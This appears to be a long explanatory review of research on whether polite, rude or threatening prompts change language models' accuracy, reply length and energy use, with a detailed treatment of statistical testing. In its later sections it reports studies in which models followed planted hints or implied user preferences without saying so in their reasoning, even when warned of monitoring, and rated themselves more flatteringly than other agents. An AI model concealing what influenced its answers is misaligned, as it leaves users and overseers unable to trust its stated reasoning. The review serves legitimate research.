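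With DeepSeek, polite users got 1.98 facts per watt-hour of electricity and impolite users got 1.33, which is 33% fewer. The abstract says that impolite users got up to 48% fewer, but this reverses the comparison, since polite users got 49% more.

A language model counted the facts. Its counts correlated at 0.70 with human counts, almost as high as the 0.73 between two people. But it counted pieces of information without checking whether they were true, and Elsweiler and colleagues acknowledge that more facts don't necessarily make an answer more useful. After the first 50 to 100 words, more text added few new facts in any style.

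### The energy cost of a "thank you"

Sending "thank you" as a separate message uses much more energy than adding "please" to a request, because the model has to produce another reply. In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) measured this energy use with 10,000 conversations that ended in thanks. Llama 3.1 8B, running on a single high-end Nvidia H100 chip, used an average of 0.245 watt-hours to process the conversation and reply to the thanks, enough to power a 5-watt LED bulb for nearly three minutes.

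The model first processes the whole conversation, largely in parallel, and then writes its reply token by token. If s is the number of tokens in the conversation and g the number in the reply, the chip's energy use in watt-hours was approximately:

- reading: 0.0000605·s + 0.005
- writing: 0.00213·g + 0.000000287·s·g − 0.0047

The formulas estimate that reading a 1,000-token conversation uses about 0.066 watt-hours and writing a 60-token reply uses about 0.140. An output token uses roughly 35 times as much energy as an input token, so the length of the reply affects energy use far more than the added polite words do. In the experiment with real requests, polite versions were on average two tokens longer and got replies 12 tokens shorter. If Llama responded in the same way, the shorter replies would save about 200 times the energy needed to read the extra words.

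These measurements don't transfer directly to commercial chatbots. Delavande and colleagues ran one conversation at a time, at high numerical precision, and reprocessed the whole conversation for each reply. Large providers save energy by handling many requests together and can also save it by storing earlier computations. But they also run larger models, which use more energy per token. In tests of the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models also tended to write longer replies to "thank you".

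At 0.245 watt-hours each, about a billion thank-you messages a day would add up to the United Nations University estimate of 87 to 98 gigawatt-hours a year.

### What counted as a better reply

Style is harder to measure than length. Mehta and colleagues claim that courtesy improves replies by up to 11% on PLUM, their set of prompts in three languages. They score quality as the unweighted average of eight automatic measures, each meant to run from 0 to 1: coherence, grammar, depth, fit with the prompt, fit with the earlier conversation, absence of toxic language, conciseness and readability.

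These measures don't assess whether a reply is true, and some are also poor substitutes for quality. Coherence, for example, is the average similarity between neighbouring sentences, so a reply that repeated itself would score well. Readability scores are higher for short words and short sentences, regardless of their meaning.

The 11% difference comes from the tone of the earlier conversation, not the tone of the request being answered. In English, Llama 3 scored 0.639 after a polite conversation, 10.6% higher than the 0.578 it scored after a rude one. Across all five models, the difference between polite and rude histories was 0.030, which was statistically significant. The tone of the current prompt had no significant effect in English.

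Part of the effect of history may come from the scoring. One of the eight measures compares the reply with the user's earlier questions. If those questions contain insults, a civil and helpful reply will probably resemble them less, and so score lower, even if it is just as good.

The evidence that the best prompt tone depends on the language is stronger for Spanish than for Hindi. In Spanish, all five models scored highest with challenging prompts, in the style of "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works? Explain it." These prompts scored 0.068 higher than friendly, polite ones, the study's clearest result. In Hindi, neither the tone of the prompt nor the earlier conversation had a significant effect. Deferential prompts did best with only two of the five models, which is weak support for advising Hindi speakers to be deferential.

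### Impatient users and longer tasks

Agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as fixing code or arranging a refund. Tone could matter more for agents because an early misjudgement affects every later step, which multiple-choice tests can't measure.

*Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*, from the US radio station NEWStalk 870, reported that chatbots are less likely to resolve a complaint that contains profanity. Even if the pattern is real, swearing may not be the cause. People tend to swear after a chatbot has already failed them, so the angriest complaints may also be the hardest to resolve. A fair test would give an agent the same task with a patient user and with an impatient one who supplied the same information, then compare how often it finished the task and how many mistakes it made.

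Extra length also uses more energy in a long task, because the model's output at each step becomes part of its input at the next. Suppose a frame adds 400 tokens to the first of 20 replies. By the formulas for Llama 3.1 8B, generating those tokens takes about 0.85 watt-hours, and processing them again at each of the 19 later steps takes another 0.46. Storing earlier computations would avoid much of that additional energy use.

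## How can a real effect be told from noise?

Most reported differences in accuracy between polite and rude prompts are only a few percentage points, and gaps of that size can appear even if tone has no effect. Researchers use significance tests to rule out chance, but a test can account for one source of random variation and miss another. The 50-question study from Penn State, in which rude prompts led to more accurate answers than polite ones, is an example.

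### Ten runs of the same fifty questions

Dobariya and Kumar compared every pair of their five tones with a paired t-test, and eight of the ten comparisons were significant. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. They reported a p-value of 0.0 for very polite against very rude prompts.

The test used ten accuracy scores for each tone, one per run, and compared the gap between the averages with the variation from run to run, which was tiny. With very polite prompts, GPT-4o got 40 questions right in six runs and 41 in the other four. The published averages and ranges imply a standard error of roughly 0.6 points for the 4-point gap, so the gap looks far too large to be chance.

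But every run used the same fifty questions, so the small p-value means only that another run on those questions would probably show the gap again. A different fifty might not show it. Running the test 100 times instead of ten would cut the standard error to about 0.2 points, but the results would still cover only the original fifty questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two kinds of uncertainty. With n questions and K runs of each, the variance of an average score is

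(Var(x) + σ²/K) / n

Here x is the model's chance of getting a particular question right, Var(x) measures how much that chance differs between questions, and σ² is the average variance between repeated answers to one question. More runs per question shrink σ²/K but do not change Var(x). In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, unlimited runs would remove only two-thirds of the variance. The same reasoning applies to a comparison of two tones, where x is the difference between the model's chances of a correct answer under each.

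### McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares two tones question by question, counting only the discordant questions, which the model gets right under one tone and wrong under the other. If tone makes no difference, each discordant question is equally likely to favour either tone, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that these questions would then split at least as unevenly as they did.

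Four points on a 50-question test is two questions. Suppose two questions went from wrong to right when the prompt became very rude, and none went the other way. If tone had no effect, each change would be equally likely to favour rudeness or politeness. Both would favour rudeness with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, and both would favour politeness with probability ¼, so p = 0.5. A lead of two questions can't give a lower p. If three questions improved and one got worse, p would be 0.63, and with six against four it would be 0.75. Getting p below 0.05 takes at least six questions whose answers changed between right and wrong, and with exactly six, all must favour the same tone (p = 2 × (½)⁶ = 0.03).

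This simplifies the study a little, since a model can get a question right in some runs and wrong in others. If rudeness had slightly raised the chance of a right answer on many questions, an analysis by question might have detected it even if no question went from always wrong to always right. But the scores would then probably have varied more between runs than they did, so the gap most likely came from a few questions.

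In their larger May 2026 study, Dobariya and Kumar used McNemar's test for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite because its runs varied too little for a t-test. On 570 questions, the accuracy losses from opening with flattery, threats or strong insults were all significant after correction for multiple tests, with p-values between 0.015 and about 3 in a billion. These openings almost certainly lowered the model's accuracy.

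For the other three models, they went back to comparing runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.3 points higher with threats than with neutral prompts, a lead of seven or eight questions, with a reported p-value of 0.004. By McNemar's test, a lead of eight is significant if the model got 10 questions right only with threats and 2 only with neutral prompts, but not if those counts were 11 and 3, and the paper doesn't give them.

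Cai and colleagues also averaged the ten runs for each question, subtracted one tone's average from the other's, and treated each question's difference as one observation. Their 95% confidence interval is the mean difference plus or minus about 1.96 × s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of questions.

For GPT-4o mini's loss on the 311 philosophy questions, the interval of 0.8 to 5.4 points implies that s was about 21 points. With the same spread but only 50 questions, the interval around a 4-point gap would run from about −2 to 10. The paper's philosophy intervals are centred on their differences, but some of its other intervals aren't, which suggests misprints.

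### How many questions are enough?

With one run per tone, the difference on each question is +1, −1 or 0. If d is the share of discordant questions and δ is the true difference in accuracy, the variance of these differences is d − δ². Miller's sample-size formula then becomes

n = 7.84(d − δ²)/δ²

The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With d = 10% and δ = 2 points, n = 7.84 × (0.1 − 0.0004)/0.0004, or about 1,950 questions.

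| Share of discordant questions | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,910 | 970 | 240 |
| 10% | 7,830 | 1,950 | 480 |
| 20% | 15,670 | 3,910 | 970 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. On a 50-question test where 10% of questions are discordant (answered correctly under one tone but not the other), no result can be significant, because even if all five favour the same tone, p is 0.06. With 570 questions and the same 10%, the smallest difference a test would reliably detect is 3.7 points, which is larger than any gap between tones that GPT-4o showed in the May 2026 study.

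Repeated runs make smaller differences detectable, but only up to a point. Miller gives the example of a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. Going from one run to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, but by the same formula unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6. He assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores. Scores from two prompts given to the same model are probably more closely correlated, so the smallest detectable differences would be lower than these.

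### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The same prompt often gets different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the top-scoring token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of a sum can change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

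The same prompt can get slightly different logits at different times, mainly because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the software adds numbers, which changes how the sums are rounded. Rounding alone wouldn't make answers vary, since a chip that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets the same result each time.

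Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a model's top token. They ran the same texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, both one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart. Nothing changed when they ran the texts one at a time again.

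A rate of 0.19% per token adds up over a long reply, and one changed token can alter everything after it. In their test on school maths problems, 53.8% of replies differed somewhere between the two settings. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that changing only the type and number of chips and the batch size made the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, vary by up to 9% at temperature zero. Few studies of tone have found effects that large.

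Meincke and colleagues found swings of around 60 points on single questions between "please" and "I order you", but there is some doubt about whether the wording caused them. To rule out chance, they treated the 100 runs of each prompt as independent. But at temperature zero, runs sent while the server is equally busy may all have the same rounding errors, and so give the same answer each time when two answers are nearly tied. Sending an identical prompt in two separate sessions would show how much the answers change when the wording stays the same. Meincke and colleagues don't report this comparison.

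The length of the prompt can affect the rounding too. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of eight changed the gap between the two leading logits at more than half of the steps when the texts were 384 tokens long, but at none when they were 512 tokens long. A polite phrase lengthens the prompt, so it might occasionally change an answer through rounding, whatever the words mean. They saw this pattern in one small model on one type of chip, so it may not be common.

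Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. A tone that raises the chance of a right answer from 49% to 51% then appears to change the answer completely. Several runs at the normal temperature would show a two-point shift.

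### Errors in marking the answers

A frame can change a score by changing the format of a reply. If an insult makes a model apologise before it answers, a scoring program written for single-letter replies may mark a correct reply wrong.

Hua and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. When they used a second model to judge the answers, both the accuracy scores and the ranking of models varied less across their twelve phrasings. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the average correlation between the rankings of four open-weight models under different phrasings rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

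Two of their other results strengthen the case. On maths problems, they used a scoring program that recognises different ways of writing the same expression, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. The fault seems to lie in crude scoring rather than in all automatic scoring. They also tested the older Llama 2 7B, and using the judge cut the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across phrasings from 14.1 points to 1.8. The stability is therefore unlikely to come simply from newer models being better trained to cope with rewording.

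The case is weaker for hard questions. On GPQA Diamond, the reported correlation between rankings rose from 0.15 to 0.90, but the higher figure includes three commercial models that the lower one leaves out. For the four open-weight models included in both figures, it rose only to 0.50. The marks on about half of the sampled questions still changed with the phrasing.

The differences that remain are also about as large as many reported effects of tone. With the judge, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge still had a standard deviation of 1.0 point across the twelve phrasings, none of which was rude or threatening. Two phrasings picked at random would differ by about 1.1 points on average, and the best and worst of twelve by about three. Ordinary rewording could therefore account for a two-point gap between one polite sentence and one rude one.

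The answer key can also contain errors. In the 50-question study, one wrong entry in the AI-written key can move a score by two points.

Whether a prompt appears to help can also depend on how many repeated answers must be right for a question to count as passed. Meincke and colleagues ran each question 100 times. The format instruction helped GPT-4o mini pass more questions when all 100 answers had to be right, but it made no significant difference when 51 were enough.

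### Was it the tone?

A significant difference between two prompts may still come from an odd phrase rather than the tone, especially in studies with one sentence per tone, such as those by Meincke, Cai and their colleagues. Suppose that accuracy varies across wordings of the same tone with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between one polite and one rude sentence then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, from the choice of wording alone, and adding more questions doesn't reduce it. Using six wordings per tone reduces it to √(2/6), or about 0.6 points.

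Prompts written in different tones often differ in length too, and sometimes only some of them request a short answer. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that models may also do better with phrases that resemble their training text. "Hey gofer, figure this out" is a rare sentence, so any effect it has could come from its rarity rather than its rudeness.

A chat app may also add text that the user doesn't see, such as a system prompt, saved memories or earlier messages, so two identical questions may reach the model in different contexts. Researchers sometimes fix the random seed, the starting number for the software's random choices, to make results repeatable. But Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a seed controls only the choice of tokens, not the server load, the added context or the model version.

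The 50-question study and its rerun gave opposite results for very polite and neutral prompts, both significant (p = 0.002 and p = 0.02). A change in the model behind the same name could explain this. Meincke and colleagues reduced this risk by using dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

Downloadable models have a similar problem because companies hosting the same weights may use different chat templates or round the weights more coarsely. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models have performed differently at different providers.

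### Many comparisons and the largest swings

Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Holm's correction guards against this by comparing the smallest of ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Seven of the eight significant results in the 50-question study would remain significant after this correction. The correction can't fix the main problem, which is that those p-values describe repeated runs of the same questions.

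In other cases, whether a difference is significant depends on how many comparisons are corrected for. The one significant difference that Meincke and colleagues found between "please" and "I order you" had a p-value of 0.006. That is below the threshold of 0.008 given by dividing 0.05 by the six comparisons between those two prompts, but above the 0.0014 given by dividing by all 36 comparisons of prompts in the report.

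After seeing the results for all 198 questions, Meincke and colleagues picked out the ten on which GPT-4o gained most from "please" and the ten on which it gained most from "I order you". If the runs were independent, 17 of these 20 differences would still be significant after dividing the 0.05 threshold by 198 to correct for the number of questions, so the selection didn't create most of them. But it probably exaggerated their size, because questions were more likely to be picked if chance had made their differences larger. Running those 20 questions again would give a fairer estimate.

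### A test design

A reader with some programming experience could test a claim about tone like this:

1. Choose one comparison in advance, such as rude against neutral prompts, and one measure, such as accuracy.
2. Write six wordings for each tone, all about the same length. Give the neutral prompts a harmless sentence instead of leaving them blank, and don't mention speed, care or format in any of them. Ask a few people to rate how polite each wording is.
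3. Collect fresh questions, since the model may have seen published benchmarks in training, and have a person check the answers. Use about 200 of them to estimate the share of discordant questions, then calculate how many more the main test needs.
4. Ask each main-test question once in each tone, with a randomly chosen wording. Use a dated model version at its normal temperature, start a new conversation every time, and mix the tones in random order so that server load affects them equally. Send the neutral prompts a second time, unchanged, to measure how often answers flip by themselves.
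5. Save the full replies and mark them without knowing the tone. Count refusals separately from wrong answers.
6. Apply McNemar's test to the discordant questions. If there are several runs per question, average them first and calculate a confidence interval across questions, as Cai and colleagues did. Then look at each wording separately, because a gap that comes from one sentence out of six is probably not an effect of tone.
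7. Repeat the whole test on a model from another company.

Detecting a 2-point difference when 10% of questions are discordant takes about 1,950 questions and, with the repeated neutral prompts, nearly 12,000 replies from the two models. Someone with only fifty questions from their own work can follow the same steps, but if 20% of those questions were discordant, the test would reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points or more.

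## Can the cause be inferred from the answers, or from the model's own account?

Researchers have proposed at least six explanations for why tone and roles change a model's answers, and each conflicts with some of the results. Accuracy scores can rule out an explanation, but they can't show what happens inside a model. Asking the model is quicker, but its account of its own behaviour is unreliable.

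### Explanations based on training

One explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to link courteous questions with careful answers and abusive ones with poor answers. Accuracy should then fall as prompts get ruder, even in models that have had only pretraining. Cai and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since milder wording usually beat very rude wording. But GPT-4o did best with the rudest prompts in Dobariya and Kumar's 2025 study, which doesn't fit. Yin and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Llama 2 70B also counts against the explanation, because the rudest prompt lowered the chat version's scores far more than those of the version that had only pretraining.

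That gap suggests that later training matters more. Kumar and Dobariya note that training on human feedback uses dialogues in which the tone of a request predicts the right style of reply. A model may therefore learn to match the user's register, or level of formality. If so, tone should affect style and length more than correctness, as it did in their July 2026 test. Polite requests should also get fuller replies than curt ones, but Alavi and colleagues found that polite requests got slightly shorter replies, even when a word-list program rather than GPT classified the requests as polite.

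A prompt can also suggest what kind of answer should follow, or what kind of character is giving it. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that prompts "influence the task representation inferred by the model". This explains why models do worse as a "careless student" or an "amateur". It doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 solved algebra problems about equally well in the roles of farmer and mathematician, or why GPT-4o did best in 2025 with openings such as "I know you are not smart, but try this." The explanation is also very flexible, since an insult could suggest either an incompetent assistant or an impatient expert who will accept only the right answer.

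### Unfamiliar wording

Rude openings may do badly because they are unusual. Researchers measure how unexpected a text is for a model by its perplexity, which *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, that is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

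Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that prompts work better when they resemble text the model saw often in training. They searched the training data of OPT, a family of models from Meta, for 108 prompts for sorting news articles by topic and found only nine of them, so they used perplexity as a substitute for frequency. For each task, they paraphrased a few handwritten prompts to get roughly 100 to 180, then tested these on three OPT models and Bloom, which ranged from 1.3 to 176 billion weights.

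On the news task, OPT 175B scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all the prompts for that task, accuracy tended to be higher when the wording was more familiar to the model, as measured by lower perplexity (perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.77). On film reviews, the same model tended to give the correct label a higher probability when the prompt was less familiar (a correlation of 0.35).

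All these prompts described the task, so the finding may not apply to insults placed before the description. The insults in the 50-question study were probably less familiar to the model than the polite openings, yet they produced the best results. Kumar and Dobariya measured the sentiment of their July openings, which ranged from 0.95 for flattery to −0.77 for the threat, but they did not measure perplexity.

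### Distraction and near-ties

Any added text might distract a model from the question. If so, longer openings should lower accuracy more, whatever their tone. In May 2026, the long flattering openings lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy the most, which fits this explanation. But in July, the same model did worse with the rude opening than with the neutral one, although the two were almost equally long.

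The sixth explanation is that almost any change of wording flips answers that were nearly tied. If so, the flips should occur mostly on questions with small margins, and gains and losses should roughly cancel out. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents and apostrophes from French questions or added typing errors. In the six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, the answers that changed were mostly those with the smallest margins. But the heavier edits lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points, about as much as many reported effects of tone.

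*Behind Aggregate Scores* tried seven alternative sets of instructions for a model that judges replies. Of 496 verdicts, 162 stayed the same under all seven and 30 changed under all seven. The average margin was 1.30 for the verdicts that never changed and 0.65 for those that always changed.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the reason that rewording affects a model's scores at all. They treat the model as a mathematical function and approximate the change in the log-probability of the right answer between two prompts with the same meaning. The size of that change is at most

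‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖

Here g measures how sensitive the log-probability is to a small change in the model's activations, and Δh is the difference between the activations for the two prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly 0 to about 70 over the model's layers, its successive stages of processing. A distance this large allows a large change in the answer, but this is only an upper limit, and the actual change may be small. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, which studied rounding errors, found that the margin distinguished the steps where the chosen token changed from those where it stayed the same, while the size of the internal disturbance did not.

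Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 points in May. Near-ties alone can't explain this drop, because random flips would also have corrected many wrong answers, so something must have shifted the answers in one direction. In Wang and colleagues' picture experiments, added text shifted LLaVA towards "no" by enough to reverse every "yes" with a margin below about 1.9. Small margins determine which answers flip, but one of the other explanations has to account for the shift.

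### The routing conjecture

In their May 2026 paper, Dobariya and Kumar tried to explain why the same tone helps one model and hurts another. They suggest that a prompt's tone routes it to one of five reasoning modes, including fast, deep-thinking and safety modes. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with threats, so they propose that threats trigger its deepest reasoning. GPT-5-nano did worst with threats, so they propose that it processes them as attempts to break its rules and diverts its reasoning to defensive checks. GPT-4o's accuracy changed little, and they describe its depth of reasoning as largely unaffected by emotion.

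They call these modes "speculative at this point" and say that closed models make the idea hard to check. Their only direct evidence is that Flash-Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones. More reasoning could explain the longer times, but so could a busier server. Flash-Lite is also not one of the two models that responded to threats in opposite ways.

Dobariya and Kumar fitted the conjecture to results they already had. It could explain threats raising accuracy, lowering it or leaving it unchanged, so those results can't count as evidence for it. The conjecture also doesn't fit all the results. Dobariya and Kumar say neutral prompts lose accuracy because they trigger the fast mode, but neutral prompts did best on two of the four models.

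The conjecture also combines two kinds of routing. Gemini 2.5 models are mixtures of experts, in which a component called a router chooses which groups of weights process each token. How long to reason before answering is a different decision.

The July study partially tests whether threats had helped by triggering hidden reasoning. Kumar and Dobariya switched off hidden reasoning in both Gemini models, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores with threats went from 1.3 points above neutral to 1.6 points below it. Losing the advantage fits that explanation, but the new openings and system prompt could also explain the result. Flash also wrote longer replies to threats than to neutral prompts, but it got fewer answers right.

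The GPT-5-nano results are harder to reconcile with the conjecture. The researchers didn't switch off this model's hidden reasoning, and the new opening still threatened permanent termination. If threats trigger defensive checks, accuracy should have fallen again, but it was half a point higher than with the neutral opening. The May threats were more abusive (one included "You are the worst of all scumbags"), so the model may have been reacting to the abuse rather than the threat. The instruction to reason step by step may also explain the different result.

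Researchers can check part of the conjecture even on a closed model. Google reports how many hidden reasoning tokens a Gemini reply uses, so a researcher could leave that reasoning on and see whether threats increase the count. Neither study reports whether they do.

### The same answers from different mechanisms

Two different mechanisms can produce the same accuracy scores. Suppose that, on any given question, two models start with the same margin m in favour of the right answer. In model A, a threat in the prompt subtracts 1 from every margin, as if it had added evidence for a wrong answer. In model B, the threat halves every margin and then subtracts 0.5, as if it had mainly weakened the influence of the question. Under greedy decoding, both models answer wrongly whenever m was below 1, so they get the same questions right and wrong.

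Measuring the margins would show the difference. A margin of 4 becomes 3 in model A and 1.5 in model B. With two options, the right answer then has a probability of 95% in model A and 82% in model B, so repeated sampling would also show the difference. But the margins don't identify the internal cause. Model B's margins could shrink because it gives less attention to the question, or because a later step lowers its confidence in every answer.

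### Tests that narrow the field

Tests that use only a model's answers can still rule out some explanations. One such test compares polite wording with neutral or nonsense text of the same length. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, used neutral text to test Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Polite and persona openings did 1.08 points better than neutral openings of the same length (90% confidence interval −0.02 to 2.22). The meaning of the added words may therefore improve results by about a point, or not at all.

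Over 2,400 items, five personas lowered Jev's accuracy by an average of 0.3 points compared with no opening, and five polite openings lowered it by 0.1. Misleading information had a much larger effect. In a task that involved routing support tickets, one line naming the wrong team as correct cut accuracy from 87% to 33%. Bodner tested only harmless frames, so the results don't cover insults or threats.

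Translating only the courtesy would help separate the effect of its meaning from that of familiar wording. If "s'il vous plaît" before an English question has the same effect as "please", the meaning probably matters. If only "please" has the effect, the cause is more likely that particular word. The multilingual studies by Yin, Mehta and their colleagues changed the language of the whole prompt, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

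Measuring margins before adding a frame tests the near-tie explanation. Bodner found that personas and courtesies barely changed the log-probability of the right option on items where Jev was unsure, but the data were too uncertain to rule out a change in accuracy of more than 2 points.

### Does written reasoning reveal the cause?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning shows what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." They then take the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

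*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

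The final answer, which is often all a user reads, reveals less about what influenced it than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4% of them the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. The count relied on keywords, so a mention of the hint was not necessarily an admission of following it.

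The effect of tone is probably harder to detect from a model's written reasoning than that of a planted hint, because tone is implied. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared stated and implied user preferences. For example, a prompt might contain either a summary of the user's political views or emails that only hinted at them. When their answers followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer if the preference was only implied. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably make them disclose the tailoring more often.

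The closest evidence on tone comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on approving or rejecting loan applications, using up to 2,500 applications for each feature varied. Gemma 3 12B approved formal applications more often than informal versions by 3.3 percentage points, and Gemma 3 27B by 4.4. The models seldom gave tone as a reason. The paper counted a feature as unmentioned if the models cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

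Arcuschin and colleagues didn't find this effect in the other five models, but their automated method may not have tested tone on all of them. Another model rewrote the applications and may have changed more than their tone. The experiment also varied the tone of a document the model was judging, not how politely a user spoke to the model.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as deception, because a short explanation can't list every influence. But a faithful explanation may still not show whether "please" affected the answer.

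### Asking the model directly

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They tested three of the models both with and without extra reasoning.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
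| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly with the behaviour, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The models' predictions seem to contain some information about how AI assistants usually behave, but little about the particular model making them. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did no better at this than smaller models. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general.

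Models are also poor at predicting what would change their answers. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked models that take both images and text whether a missing input, such as a film poster, would change an answer they had already given. The researchers then supplied the input and tried several wordings of the question. In 52 of 64 comparisons, the answers changed more often than the models had predicted. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models could write different versions of a prompt but couldn't predict which would work best for them.

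Some experiments suggest that language models have a limited ability to detect changes to their internal activations. In 2025, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Claude models, a technique called steering. The models sometimes reported correctly that something had interfered with them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) repeated the test on open-weight models and added a condition that replaced steering with a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could detect steering, but they often reported the prompt as interference with their activations too. Even when they were given the option of answering that the prompt was responsible, they didn't reliably tell the two apart.

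Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could produce the same reports as real self-monitoring. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to self-monitoring, arguing that models process information about their internal state before they report it and that detecting an anomaly may be the first stage.

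*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on whether models have access to their own internal states "mixed" and compares it with classic experiments in which people confidently gave wrong reasons for their own choices. Even if models can sometimes detect a strong artificial signal, they may not detect the much smaller effect of a "please".

A model's statement that politeness does or doesn't affect its answers is very weak evidence. Checking whether "please" changed an answer requires the answer the model would have given without the word, and a model responding to one prompt has no record of that other answer. Its statement may only repeat what people have written about chatbots, including popular prompting tips. It can still suggest something to test, for example if its written reasoning describes the user as sounding angry and wanting a quick reply.

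## What has been found inside models about tone and roles?

Researchers who can read a model's activations can test explanations that its answers alone can't settle. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, and companies can do it with their own closed models. Researchers have found activation patterns that correspond to emotions, character traits and roles, and strengthening or weakening these patterns changes what models do. Very little of this research deals with polite or rude users, and even less measures whether answers are correct.

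### Reading a property from activations

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model from 2024, has 46 layers and 4,608 numbers per token.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from these numbers. To build one for rudeness, a researcher would run a model on many rude and polite prompts, record the activations at one layer, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) did this for seven basic emotions. It used about 400,000 short texts and several Qwen3 and Llama models. The emotional signal was strongest in the middle layers, and the probes could still detect the opening tone hundreds of tokens later.

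A successful probe shows only a correlation, so the activations may contain information about tone that has no effect on the answer. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) cites experiments in which probes detected signs of hallucination (made-up statements), but adding the probes' directions to the activations did not correct the model.

A simpler way to find such a pattern is to subtract one average from another:

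v = mean(h | frame A) − mean(h | frame B)

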